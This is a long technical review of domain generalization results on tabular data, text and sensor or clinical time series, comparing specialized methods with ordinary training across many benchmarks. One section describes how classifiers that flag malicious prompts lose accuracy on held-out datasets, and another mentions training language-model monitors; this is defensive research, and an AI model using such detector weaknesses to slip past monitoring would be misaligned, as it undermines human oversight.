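The comparison measures how far each model's performance falls, so it can favour a model that starts lower, as the performance gaps in TableShift can. It also covers only numerical columns and gaps that the researchers created in the data, with no change in P(Y|X). If the hospital group's new patients fall into a gap in its existing records, an additive model would be worth trying alongside boosted trees. The study gives no reason to expect an advantage when the new patients have a different risk from similar existing patients.

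### Which findings from images carry over

The difficulty of beating ordinary training (ERM) is the image-benchmark finding that carries over best to tabular data. TableShift, Wild-Tab, and Nastl and Hardt's study all found no specialized method that consistently beat ERM. Boosted trees count as ERM too, because they minimize average error on the pooled data just as an ordinary network does. The choice of underlying model also matters, as it does on images. Replacing a neural network with boosted trees can help more on a table than a new objective does, much as switching to a newer pretrained network did on images.

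The reasons are only partly the same as on images. There, one rule is usually right in every domain, and pretraining and augmentation help ERM find it. One rule can also be right across domains in a table with mainly X-shift, and standard models can approximate it without pretraining. Nastl and Hardt suggest that if the domains contain the same kinds of rows in different proportions, the best predictor for one is also the best for the others, and standard models come close to it when there are few columns.

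When the relationship between features and labels changes sharply across domains (a strong Y|X-shift), empirical risk minimization (ERM) may still outperform other methods because a missing variable leaves them no stable relationship to learn, in which case all methods do badly. The gains in Liu and colleagues' work came from adding a new column and new labels, not from a training method.

Ordinary training might also have an advantage on tables because their columns are more often causes of the outcome, whereas a picture is arguably an effect of its label. *When Shift Happens* (2025), an earlier paper on the hidden-variable explanation, tested this by simulating tables with 50 columns and varying how many were causes and how many were effects. Ordinary methods performed well at every mix, although no method was best at all of them. The direction of causation is therefore unlikely to be the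 main explanation.

A near-tie between methods means different things for different tables. If the hospital group compares its five hospitals and finds mostly X-shift, a tie suggests that ordinary training has already learned most of the useful patterns in the data. If it finds a large Y|X-shift, all the methods may be equally wrong about the sixth hospital, and the group would gain more from finding out what information is missing from its records.

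Averaging a network's weights during training did well in several image comparisons, but TableShift, Wild-Tab and Nastl and Hardt's study did not include it. They also left out pretrained tabular models such as TabPFN. For data that change over time, Cai and Ye, in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, attribute part of neural networks' poor performance to how researchers divide the data into training and validation sets. Some of the poor results for networks on tables may therefore be due more to the evaluation than to the networks.

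## How domain generalization methods do on text

Most text classifiers start from models pretrained on much of the web, so finding data that are new to them is harder than it is with tables.

### What changes between text domains

A text domain can be a topic, an author, a platform, a time period, a language or a set of annotation rules. Often the main difference between domains is the wording. A customer whose parcel is late may write "Delivery took three weeks, which is unacceptable" in a product review and "3 wks and still no pkg" on a social network. The two messages have no words in common, but any reader would call both negative, so this is an X-shift.

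In a Y|X-shift, the same words get a different label. "You're trash" can be banter between friends on a gaming platform and harassment on a school forum. A page about the Mexican beer was relevant to far fewer searches for "corona" in 2020 than in 2019. Labels can also change because the labeling rules differ. If one moderation team counts all swearing as toxic and another counts only attacks on people, they will label a comment about "this damn printer" differently.

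### Amazon reviews and online comments in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of realistic shifts, includes two tasks with ordinary prose. One is to predict how many stars, from one to five, an Amazon customer gave with a review. The test reviews come from customers who are not in the training data. The other task, CivilComments, is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Each group consists of either the toxic or the non-toxic comments that mention one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black.

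The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last four columns show accuracy for the Amazon customer at the 10th percentile and for the worst group of comments.

| Task | ERM, average | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| CivilComments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

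On the Amazon reviews, no method beat ERM. The 18-point gap in ERM's row is between its average accuracy and its accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops on new customers. Part of the gap is due to chance. If every customer had written 75 reviews and the model had a 72 percent chance of getting each one right, its accuracy for the customer at the 10th percentile would still be only about 65 percent. Some of the rest may be a Y|X-shift, because customers use the stars differently. One reviewer complained that the colour of some shoes faded quickly but gave them five stars, while another had a single small complaint and gave four.

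On CivilComments, Group DRO, CORAL and IRM all beat ERM by about ten points or more. But every identity in the test data also occurs in the training data, so the task measures accuracy on small known groups, not on an unseen domain. Group DRO optimizes for the worst groups, which is close to what the benchmark measures. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to their implementation, which sampled the small groups more often, rather than to the methods themselves. The results are good evidence for rebalancing known groups.

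Koh and colleagues kept only shifts that substantially reduced performance. The shifts they left out include Amazon reviews from other product categories and later periods, and Yelp reviews from other users and later periods. A sentiment classifier can therefore handle a new topic or author with little loss of performance.

### How BOSS chose its test sets

Researchers had often picked test sets for text by popularity, and some popular pairs of datasets hardly differed. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, a benchmark with stricter selection rules. It has five tasks, each with one large, varied training dataset and three test datasets. They took at most one test dataset from each source of text, discarded candidates too similar in meaning to the training data, and then preferred the one on which a trained model lost the most accuracy.

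For sentiment, the language model T5-large was trained on Amazon reviews labeled positive, neutral or negative. The table shows five of the datasets it was tested on. Similarity compares the average meaning of the texts, as represented by another language model, on a scale where 100 means identical.

| Test data | Similarity to training data | Accuracy (%) | In BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9 | For training |
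| Yelp reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 | No |
| SST, film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2 | Yes |
| SemEval, tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 | Yes |
| DynaSent, sentences meant to be hard for models | 57.3 | 47.4 | Yes |

DynaSent is more similar to the training data than the Yelp reviews are, but accuracy on it is 42 points lower. Judging by distance from the training data would have wrongly predicted lower accuracy on Yelp. Some of the losses may also come from differences in labelling. Amazon customers chose their own star ratings, while annotators labelled the tweets, and a three-star review may not match an annotator's idea of "neutral".

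Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning, which is ERM starting from a pretrained model, with five methods meant to make text models more robust. Each task had only one training dataset, so they could not test methods such as IRM that need several domains. FreeLB, which trains on slightly altered representations of the words, did best of the five. It beat plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 test datasets, with an average score of 55.2 against 54.3. Label smoothing averaged 54.0 and focal loss 53.8. The scores are nearly tied, as they were on images, although the methods are different.

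In one task, natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Random edits to the words lowered accuracy on data like the training data from 89.4 to 65.6 percent. Deleting a "not" can reverse the right answer, so the edited examples probably had many wrong labels.

Yuan and colleagues also plotted in-distribution against out-of-distribution scores while varying the model's size, the amount of data and the length of training. For sentiment, name recognition and most toxicity tests, the points followed a rising line. For inference, the plot was mostly V-shaped, with out-of-distribution accuracy falling and then rising as the model improved. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, and learn the actual task later. On comments that an automated attack had altered to fool a classifier, accuracy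 kept falling as the model improved.

A good result on one unseen text dataset may not carry over to the next. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on one inference dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training. For each test dataset, they predicted accuracy from in-distribution accuracy and kept the difference between actual and predicted accuracy. They then computed

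ρ = corr(s₁ − f₁(s), s₂ − f₂(s)),

where s is in-distribution accuracy, s₁ and s₂ are the accuracies on two unseen datasets, and f₁ and f₂ are the predictions. If robustness were one general property, ρ would usually be positive. It was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and the same pair could change sign from one model to another. The largest OPT model, for instance, scored 86.0 percent on one unseen dataset and 49.7 percent on another, where guessing gives 50. The researchers used at most 128 training examples, so some of the disorder may be noise. Still, a method that beats ERM on a single unseen text dataset has shown little about others.

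### Holding out whole datasets of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which are inputs designed to make a language model misbehave. The study used 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47 percent of them malicious, and merged two closely related datasets for testing. The main classifier was a logistic regression on the 4,096 numbers that the last layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes at the end of the user's message.

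The usual evaluation splits the pooled prompts at random, so each dataset contributes to both training and test data. Fomin compared this with holding out each of the 17 datasets in turn. The table gives AUROC for four language models.

| Language model | Random split | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
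| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Six of the datasets provide official test sets, but these were no better at revealing the problem. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on them was 0.997, because their prompts come from the same sources as the training data. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by between 1.2 points (97.9 to 96.7 percent) and 25.4 points (94.5 to 69.1 percent).

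The benchmark's composition helps explain the high scores on a random split. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones. Based on the dataset sizes and proportions that Fomin lists, a classifier that only recognized which dataset each prompt came from and gave that dataset's more common label would be right about 90 percent of the time. Recognizing the dataset is easy, since a second classifier trained to do so from the same 4,096 numbers was 89.1 percent accurate. The same problem would arise if a hospital group collected the letters of readmitted patients from one hospital and all the other letters from another.

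Single-label datasets don't fully explain the loss, since holding out the dataset still lowered accuracy by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of labels. The 8.4-point figure is also less reliable because it pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. If one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, the pooled AUROC falls even when each ranks its own prompts well. The accuracy losses on individual datasets don't depend on this pooling.

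Fomin then tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how each changed overall accuracy on held-out datasets, in percentage points. The last row is for Gemma-3-27B, and the others are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by 1/(size of their dataset) | −1.0 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
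| Weight prompts by 1/√(size of their dataset) | −0.5 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts | 0.0 |
| DANN | +0.4 |
| Remove features whose weight depends on one dataset | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to closing the gap, though the comparison is rough because the gap is measured in AUROC and the changes in accuracy. DANN's effect on individual datasets also varied widely between runs. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist.

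For the first remedy, Fomin found the 16 directions (weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers) that the dataset classifier relied on most and removed them from the data before training the prompt classifier. This lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. If the 16 directions had carried only information about the source, removing them should not have lowered accuracy. The prompt classifier had also placed 9.2 percent of its weight in those directions, compared with about 0.4 percent (16/4,096) expected by chance.

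The signals for dataset identity and for the label therefore overlap, so removing one damages the other. After the removal, accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. DANN also relies on separating the two signals, since it trains features so that the domain can't be predicted from them. Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to feature alignment applies especially strongly here because many of these domains contain only one label. Fomin doesn't claim that the overlap causes the gap. When 14 features identified as shortcuts were removed from a related Llama classifier, its AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information.

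Holding out one dataset may be too easy a test, since similar datasets remain in training. When Fomin held out whole categories of attack, accuracy fell by another 2.6 points.

### Text that drifts over time

Periods differ from most other domains because they have an order. A method can use the order to estimate where the data are heading, while ERM on pooled years ignores it. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, present such a method, LoTiC. It builds on LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a large model by leaving its weights W₀ unchanged and adding a small trainable update, the product of two thin matrices B and A. LoTiC puts a matrix that depends on time between them:

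W(t) = W₀ + B · exp(tM) · A.

B, A and M are the same for all periods, and training fits them to the known years. M is only 8 × 8 in these experiments. Predictions for a later year use that year's t.

The method assumes that the best update changes smoothly within a few dimensions, and that it follows the same rule after the last training year. If M were a single number m, the update would grow or shrink by the factor eᵐ each year. Because M is a matrix, the update can also rotate, so the method can represent steady trends and regular cycles. It can't predict a sudden event, such as the American retailer's promotion.

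The researchers tested LoTiC on three text tasks. In the first, models trained on HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2015 predicted the news category of headlines from 2016 to 2018. In the second, models trained on titles of scientific papers from 2007 to 2016 predicted the subject, out of 172, of titles from 2017 to 2022. In the third, models trained on news articles from 2012 to 2017 wrote the next sentence of articles from 2018 to 2021. The table gives percent error for the first two tasks (lower is better) and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the real sentence, for the third (higher is better). "Year by year" means fine-tuning one model on each year in turn, and TEA is another method for temporal shifts.

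| Task | Model | ERM | Year by year | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | DistilBERT | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| Headlines | Qwen3-0.6B | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
| Headlines | Llama-3-8B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| Paper titles | DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| Paper titles | Qwen3-0.6B | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| Paper titles | Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
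| News (ROUGE-L) | Qwen3-0.6B | 11.4 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| News (ROUGE-L) | Llama-3-8B | 12.2 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 14.3 |

LoTiC beat ERM in all eight rows of results. No specialized method beat ERM that consistently on tabular data. LoTiC's largest gain was 4.8 points, on paper titles with Qwen3. With Llama-3-8B, it gained 0.3 points on headlines, no more than the variation between runs, and did worse than plain year-by-year training on paper titles. On both classification tasks, switching from Qwen3 to Llama-3 reduced the error more than LoTiC did.

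The gains were much larger on an artificial dataset in which two clouds of points rotate by 18 degrees from one period to the next. LoTiC reduced DistilBERT's error on it from 18.5 to 0.6 percent. The steady rotation fits the method's assumption unusually well, so the text results are a better guide to real drift. Hospitals have no natural order, so LoTiC would not help the hospital group with its sixth hospital, but it might help with gradual changes in how doctors write.

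Independent evidence suggests that gradual drift is common in text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate language model on each year of three large web collections and tested it on the other years. Because some years are harder to predict than others, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year from the loss of each other model on that year. This excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training and test years, and faster when the test year was the later one. Some of the drift comes from changes in how the pages were collected rather than in how people write. The sharpest change in topics and sources came in 2017, when the organization that collects the pages widened its coverage.

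Drift also doesn't always lower accuracy. Thomas and colleagues found that two GPT-5.6 models did worse on newer material when predicting scientific citations, but better when answering questions about the news. Across 19 open models and 12 dated datasets, a model's accuracy on the latest year predicted its accuracy the next year with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did. A benchmark score that doesn't separate examples by date therefore mixes recent examples with older ones that are less useful for predicting future accuracy.

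### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

In the BOSS study, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.2 percent on DynaSent when given a few Amazon reviews as examples in its prompt, while the fine-tuned T5 model scored 47.4 percent. The gap may not reflect better generalization, because Yuan and colleagues warn that the large models may have seen the test datasets during pretraining. They consider a shift in time the only confirmed shift for such models. The same doubt applies to CLIP and drawings. If a model has memorized test examples with their labels, its score is too high. If it has only read many similar texts, the score may be a fair estimate of performance on more texts of that kind, but it is not evidence about a new kind.

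"Unseen" often means only that a dataset was not used in fine-tuning. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), a study of Italian medical text, fine-tuning improved small language models on six such datasets, but by considerably less than on the datasets used for training. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, did better overall with four examples in its prompt. This comparison is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether the larger model generalizes better or was pretrained on a wider range of text.

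**Text written after a model's training cutoff** can't have been in its training data, though it may repeat older text. To choose such text, testers need to know the cutoff, which developers don't always declare. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by asking models about recent events.

Some researchers also use a model's training cutoff to check older test questions. If accuracy drops on questions published after the cutoff, they infer that the model had memorized earlier ones. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show that the result depends on how the questions are written. They had a language model turn theorems from mathematics and physics papers into 1,643 questions. Eight models scored 2.2 points higher, on average, on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. With fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from abstracts, accuracy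 mostly fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models in one comparison and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three others. So the absence of a drop doesn't rule out memorization, and a drop could also occur because later questions are harder or concern new subjects.

**Private corpora** avoid the problem of dates if the texts have never been public, as with the hospital group's discharge letters. The letters test how a language model performs at an unfamiliar institution, which is what the group needs to know. They don't test it on an unfamiliar kind of text, because it will have been trained on other medical writing.

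**New annotation rules** can make a valid test even with familiar texts, because the model can't have memorized labels that nobody had assigned. They also create a Y|X-shift for which a language model has an advantage over an ordinary classifier, because users can state the new rule in the prompt. Fine-tuning can weaken this advantage. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models on many classification tasks, each with its own instructions. The training partly carried over to new tasks in related domains, but the models could fail to follow completely different instructions for texts from a training domain. Mixing in general instruction-following examples reduced these failures. If the sixth hospital doesn't count planned returns for chemotherapy as readmissions, the group could relabel some of its existing letters by that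 rule and check whether its model follows the change.

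## How domain generalization methods do on sensor and clinical time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as a patient's heart rate every hour or a motor's vibration thousands of times a second. Web-scale pretraining makes results on photographs and text hard to interpret, but it matters less for time series because researchers have mostly trained their networks on the sensor data alone. The evidence for tables is similar in this respect, but time series datasets often have fewer domains, and records from the same domain are more alike.

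### What changes between sensor domains

A fitness tracker's readings depend on the wearer's build and gait, the device, its position on the body and how often it takes a reading. Some of these differences are easy to correct. If the wearer takes two steps a second, a tracker records 25 readings per step at 50 readings a second, but only 12.5 at 25 readings a second. A model built for the faster rate would classify the walk as a sprint unless both recordings were converted to the same rate. Conditions also vary for other sensors, since motors run at different speeds and outdoor instruments operate in different climates and seasons.

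It is harder to correct for a change in position, such as moving an accelerometer (which measures acceleration along three axes) from the wrist to the hip. Two jolts a second at the hip nearly always mean walking, but at the wrist they can also come from someone standing still and chopping vegetables. A steady signal at the hip means that the wearer is not walking, but at the wrist it could come from someone pushing a shopping trolley. This is a Y|X-shift if the data don't record the position, but if they do, a model trained on both positions can learn a rule for each.

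Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how much a phone's position on the body changes the inputs. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of smartphone datasets apart, and scored each pair from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly separable). The average score was 0.91 when only the position differed (thigh, shin, upper arm or waist), and 0.78 when the position was roughly the same but the people, device and procedure differed. The averages cover only six and four pairs respectively, but they suggest that moving a phone to another part of the body can change the inputs more than giving it to another person.

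In hospitals, staff also choose what to measure. One hospital may test blood lactate only when a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while another tests every new patient. The presence of a lactate result, whatever its value, is therefore a warning sign only in the first hospital, even if the disease behaves identically in both. Filling each gap with the last known value, a common way to prepare such data, makes it harder for a model to detect when staff took a measurement, but the values present still depend on which patients staff chose to test.

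### Intensive care records with an artificial shift

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on clinical time series in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM, CORAL and group DRO, at predicting which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The inputs were vital signs and laboratory results from the first 48 hours. The data covered 30,680 patients, and the domains were regions of the United States, each with many hospitals. They trained the models on the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested them on the South.

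ERM had an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, and the other methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876. A model trained on southern patients scored only 0.852, so there was apparently no harmful shift for the methods to overcome. Pooling many hospitals into a region probably averages out much of what makes a single hospital unusual, so we can't infer much from this result about the hospital group's sixth hospital.

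Zhang and colleagues then created a shift by adding a column that copied the outcome, with some of the copies reversed. In the South, 90 percent of the copies were wrong. Half were wrong in the validation domain, which consisted of hospitals with no recorded region. The table shows the AUROC in the South for three error rates in the training regions, under two rules for choosing the model.

| Wrong copies in the training regions | ERM, training-domain validation | Best other method | ERM, validation domain | Best other method |
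|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20% | 0.305 | 0.400 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| 20 to 40% | 0.694 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| 40 to 60% | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| No added column | 0.879 | – | 0.871 | – |

The specialized methods helped noticeably only when the misleading column was very reliable in training, and even then they scored far below a model trained without that column. In the top row, the best of them under training-domain validation still ranked patients worse than chance (0.5). The table also overstates their performance, because it shows the best of seven methods, picked after the results were known. Changing the selection rule raised ERM's score by 0.37, about four times as much as changing the method did, but the new rule requires labelled data from a domain where the misleading correlation has already weakened.

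In another experiment, the researchers selectively removed records so that most of the remaining men in the training regions had died and most of the women had survived. In the South, they made death more common among women. ERM scored 0.652 with the patient's sex as an input and 0.766 without it. No other method beat ERM by more than 0.016 in either case under training-domain validation. Removing the sex column therefore improved the score much more than switching to any other training method, although it required knowing which column to remove.

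The paper's chest X-rays are a separate case, because they are images and the shift between hospitals was real. The models were trained on two American datasets and tested on one from outside the United States. For eight findings together, ERM had an average AUROC of 0.862, and no other method scored above 0.857. A model trained on the target dataset scored 0.894. For pneumonia alone, CORAL scored 0.756 and ERM 0.718, but ERM's result varied by about 0.05 between repetitions.

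### Brain waves and motion sensors in WOODS

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) applied DomainBed's tuning procedure to ten time-series datasets. Four of them use real sensor data and test on a held-out machine, group of people, research group or device. The table gives accuracy in percent under training-domain validation. IB-ERM is ERM with an added penalty that compresses the features.

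| Task | Domains | In-distribution | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage from brain waves | 5 recording machines | 75.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 58.7 | 48.6 |
| Sleep stage from brain waves | 4 age groups | 72.5 | 67.3 | 69.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 |
| Imagined movement from brain waves | 3 research groups | 73.6 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Physical activity from motion | 5 phones and watches | 93.4 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 83.2 |

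All four shifts reduced accuracy, by 5 to 12 points. IB-ERM's average is about half a point above ERM's, which is within the uncertainty of the individual results. IRM and V-REx did worse than ERM on every task. Both methods compare the training domains with each other, and with only two to four domains here, a single unusual machine can look like a general pattern.

Yet IRM and V-REx were the clear winners on an artificial dataset in the same benchmark, so success on artificial signals did not predict success on real ones. The dataset recreates Colored MNIST with waves, using a low frequency in place of colour and a high frequency in place of the digit's shape, and the results followed the same pattern. When models were selected using labelled test data, V-REx reached 63.7 percent, IRM 58.8 and ERM 12.1. When they were selected using training-domain validation, every method scored between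 9 and 11 percent.

WOODS also treats periods within one series as domains. In an example from the paper, a smartwatch learns that heart rates are low at night, then raises a false alarm when its wearer works a night shift. The relationship between hour and heart rate has changed for the same person and device, so holding out a different wearer would not test for this kind of shift.

### Hand-made features and deep networks

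Before deep learning, engineers converted each stretch of signal into a list of chosen quantities, such as its average, its variability and its main frequencies. Bento, Rebelo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Handcrafted Features and Deep Neural Representations for Domain Generalization*, tested whether these handcrafted features are still useful. They used five public datasets of people walking, running, sitting, standing and climbing stairs, converted to the same sampling rate and labels. They computed 192 features from each five-second window and gave them to a logistic regression or a small neural network. They compared these models with three deep convolutional networks, which learn their own features from the signal.

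The deep networks did better than the hand-made features when training and test windows were drawn at random from the same datasets. The hand-made features did better as the test data became less like the training data, for example when the researchers held out a whole dataset. Deep networks that also received the hand-made features closed much of the gap. A plausible reason is that a quantity like the main frequency of a step means much the same on any phone, while a deep network can also learn details peculiar to the phones it was trained on.

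Physical knowledge can also provide an exact invariance. Bento and colleagues added the magnitude of the acceleration,

√(x² + y² + z²),

to the signals from the three axes. A phone lying flat reads about (0, 0, 9.8) metres per second squared because of gravity, and a phone on its edge reads (9.8, 0, 0). The magnitude is 9.8 in both positions. Training on rotated copies would teach a network this only approximately, whereas the formula guarantees it for every rotation. The magnitude discards the direction of gravity, so the researchers also kept the original axes, and their models could still come to depend on how people carried the phones.

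There has been less evidence since then than the popularity of deep networks would suggest. *Human Activity Recognition, Monitoring, and Analysis*, an editorial, reports that a later article on regularization again found advantages for hand-made features when enough background knowledge was available. But the editorial describes this result as consistent with the same authors' earlier conclusions, so it is not independent confirmation. Napoli and Borin's 2026 benchmark is far larger but compares only neural networks, so it can test the finding about ERM but not the one about hand-made features.

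The finding about ERM still holds. Napoli and Borin ran more than 410,000 experiments with four networks and 13 training objectives, holding out either one of six smartphone datasets or one of four positions on the body. Under training-domain validation, no objective significantly beat ERM in either setting. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over all the hyperparameter settings they tried. It includes two changes to the network and one form of pretraining.

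| Change to ordinary training | New dataset | New position |
|---|---|---|
| ERM++ (includes averaging the network's weights) | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| CORAL | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Group DRO | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| V-REx | −7.0 | −1.0 |
| MixStyle (mixes feature statistics to imitate new styles) | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| DDG (adapts the network's filters to each input) | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| TF-C (pretraining on the unlabelled training signals) | −0.4 | +1.5 |

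MixStyle was developed for images, where domains often differ in style. It lowered accuracy on a new sensor dataset. Style transfer similarly failed to help on photo collections whose domains differ in ways other than style. ERM++ was the strongest alternative objective. After tuning, it gained 0.8 points on new datasets, but this was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that weight averaging, which did well on images, also helps on time series.

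Combinations did better. ERM++ with DDG raised accuracy on new datasets by 2.9 points to 70.5 percent, and adding pretraining raised accuracy at new positions by 4.9 points to 52.5 percent. But Napoli and Borin ranked 260 combinations by their accuracy on the test domains, so some of the winners' lead is probably luck. A user without test labels would also have trouble training these combinations well. Using accuracy on the known domains to decide when to stop training achieved 53 percent of the available gain on new datasets and only 26 percent at new positions.

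### Thousands of windows from a few people

Five-second windows from the same walk are near-copies because they share a person, phone and pavement, whereas two photographs of dogs in the same art style usually show different dogs. A random split puts these near-copies in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognizing the walk. Bento and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy was 99.85 percent when windows were split randomly and 85.1 percent when the test person was new. Another study, which used hand-crafted features, found 98 and 85.4 percent, respectively.

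The resemblance also makes a test set smaller than it looks. If n windows come from several people, with m windows each, and ρ is the correlation between a model's errors on two windows from the same person, the windows are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten people, 1,000 windows each and ρ = 0.2, the 10,000 windows are worth about 50. An accuracy of 80 percent then has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, not 0.4. Two methods tested on the same ten people share some of this error, so their difference can be more precise than either score. The hospital group has the same problem one level up, since even a hundred thousand patient records come from only five hospitals.

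### Motors at unseen speeds

The motor data in MMDG-Bench, a benchmark by Dong and colleagues, show how much accuracy depends on which domains are available for training. The data contain vibration and sound from motors that are healthy or have one of five artificial faults. Motors in each condition were recorded at 5, 10, 20 and 30 turns per second, and each speed is a domain. The domains are labelled D1 to D4. These labels probably follow the order of speed, since models transfer best between domains with neighbouring numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent. MOOSA, the best of eight specialized methods, also trains the network to predict one kind of signal from the other and to reassemble shuffled pieces.

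| Trained on | Tested on D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, ERM | – | 45.1 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| D2, ERM | 50.0 | – | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| D3, ERM | 21.4 | 58.3 | – | 80.2 |
| D4, ERM | 18.0 | 37.8 | 74.3 | – |
| The other three, ERM | 42.3 | 83.9 | 76.3 | 77.2 |
| The other three, MOOSA | 51.1 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 83.9 |

The model transferred from D1 to D4 was right 4.9 percent of the time. Guessing among six equally common states would be right 17 percent of the time, so the model must have systematically mistaken one state for another.

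With three training speeds, MOOSA beat ERM at every test speed, by 8.3 points on average. This is the clearest exception in sensor data to the rule that specialized methods hardly improve on ERM, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The published search ranges list settings for each specialized method but none for ERM, so MOOSA's result was selected from eleven versions, while ERM may have had only one. The ranking of methods also doesn't hold on other tasks. MBCD, the best method at recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound, came last on the motors, slightly behind ERM.

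Dong and colleagues advise users to collect another training domain before looking for a better method. ERM averaged 42.6 percent with one training speed and 69.9 percent with three, a gain of 27 points. But most of that gain seems to come from having a similar speed in the training data. With the best single training speed for each test speed, ERM already averages 65.7 percent, and for D1 and D4 that single speed beats all three together. A factory that can record one more speed should therefore choose one close to the speed it expects to use.

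Knowledge of how motors work could reduce the shift itself. If a damaged part strikes its housing three times per turn, it produces a peak in the vibration at 30 hertz when the motor runs at 10 turns a second. A healthy motor that shakes slightly once per turn produces a peak at the same frequency at 30 turns a second, so a network that associates 30 hertz with damage will raise a false alarm at the higher speed. Dividing each frequency by the rotation speed gives three per turn for the damaged part and one per turn for the healthy motor at any speed. The benchmark's networks received only vibration and sound, but factory operators usually know how fast their motors turn. The housing's resonances don't change with speed, so a model may need the original frequencies as well.

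The benchmark includes every fault at every speed, but in a real factory, operators may slow down a motor that sounds damaged. Low speed would then predict a fault in the factory's records, and feature alignment could remove part of the evidence for damage. Domain and label are also correlated in the intensive care data, where 9.4 percent of patients died in the Midwest and 14.4 percent in the West.

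Each recording in the motor data lasts 6.4 seconds (163,840 readings at 25,600 readings a second). If training and test windows came from the same recording, part of the 99.9 percent accuracy of a model trained on the test speed could also come from recognizing the recording rather than the fault.

Sensors can also fail or pick up interference. For models trained on D1 and tested on D2, adding random noise to the signals cut the accuracy of all nine methods, including ERM, to between 17 and 28 percent. MBCD's accuracy fell from 63.3 percent, the highest of the nine, to 17.2 percent, one of the lowest.

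### Ecosystem measurements at unseen sites

With only three to six domains, the specialized methods may have had too few to learn from. *FLUXtrapolation* (Fries, Jung and colleagues, 2026) offers a test with many more. Its benchmark contains hourly data from 2015 to 2022 from 207 towers that measure how much carbon dioxide and water vapour pass between an ecosystem and the air. Scientists want to estimate these flows where no tower exists, using 13 inputs available worldwide, such as air temperature, vegetation type and satellite measurements.

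The benchmark has three tests. In the first, models train on data from 2015 to 2018 and predict later years at the same sites. The second holds out 40 random sites, and the third holds out the 40 warmest. According to a domain classifier, the inputs differed least in the later years and most at the warmest sites. Fries and colleagues also estimated changes in P(Y|X), much as DISDE does, and these followed a different order. For water loss from soil and plants, the changes were pronounced at the warmest sites and smaller at the random ones. They were also pronounced in the later years, so models faced Y|X-shift even at sites they had trained on.

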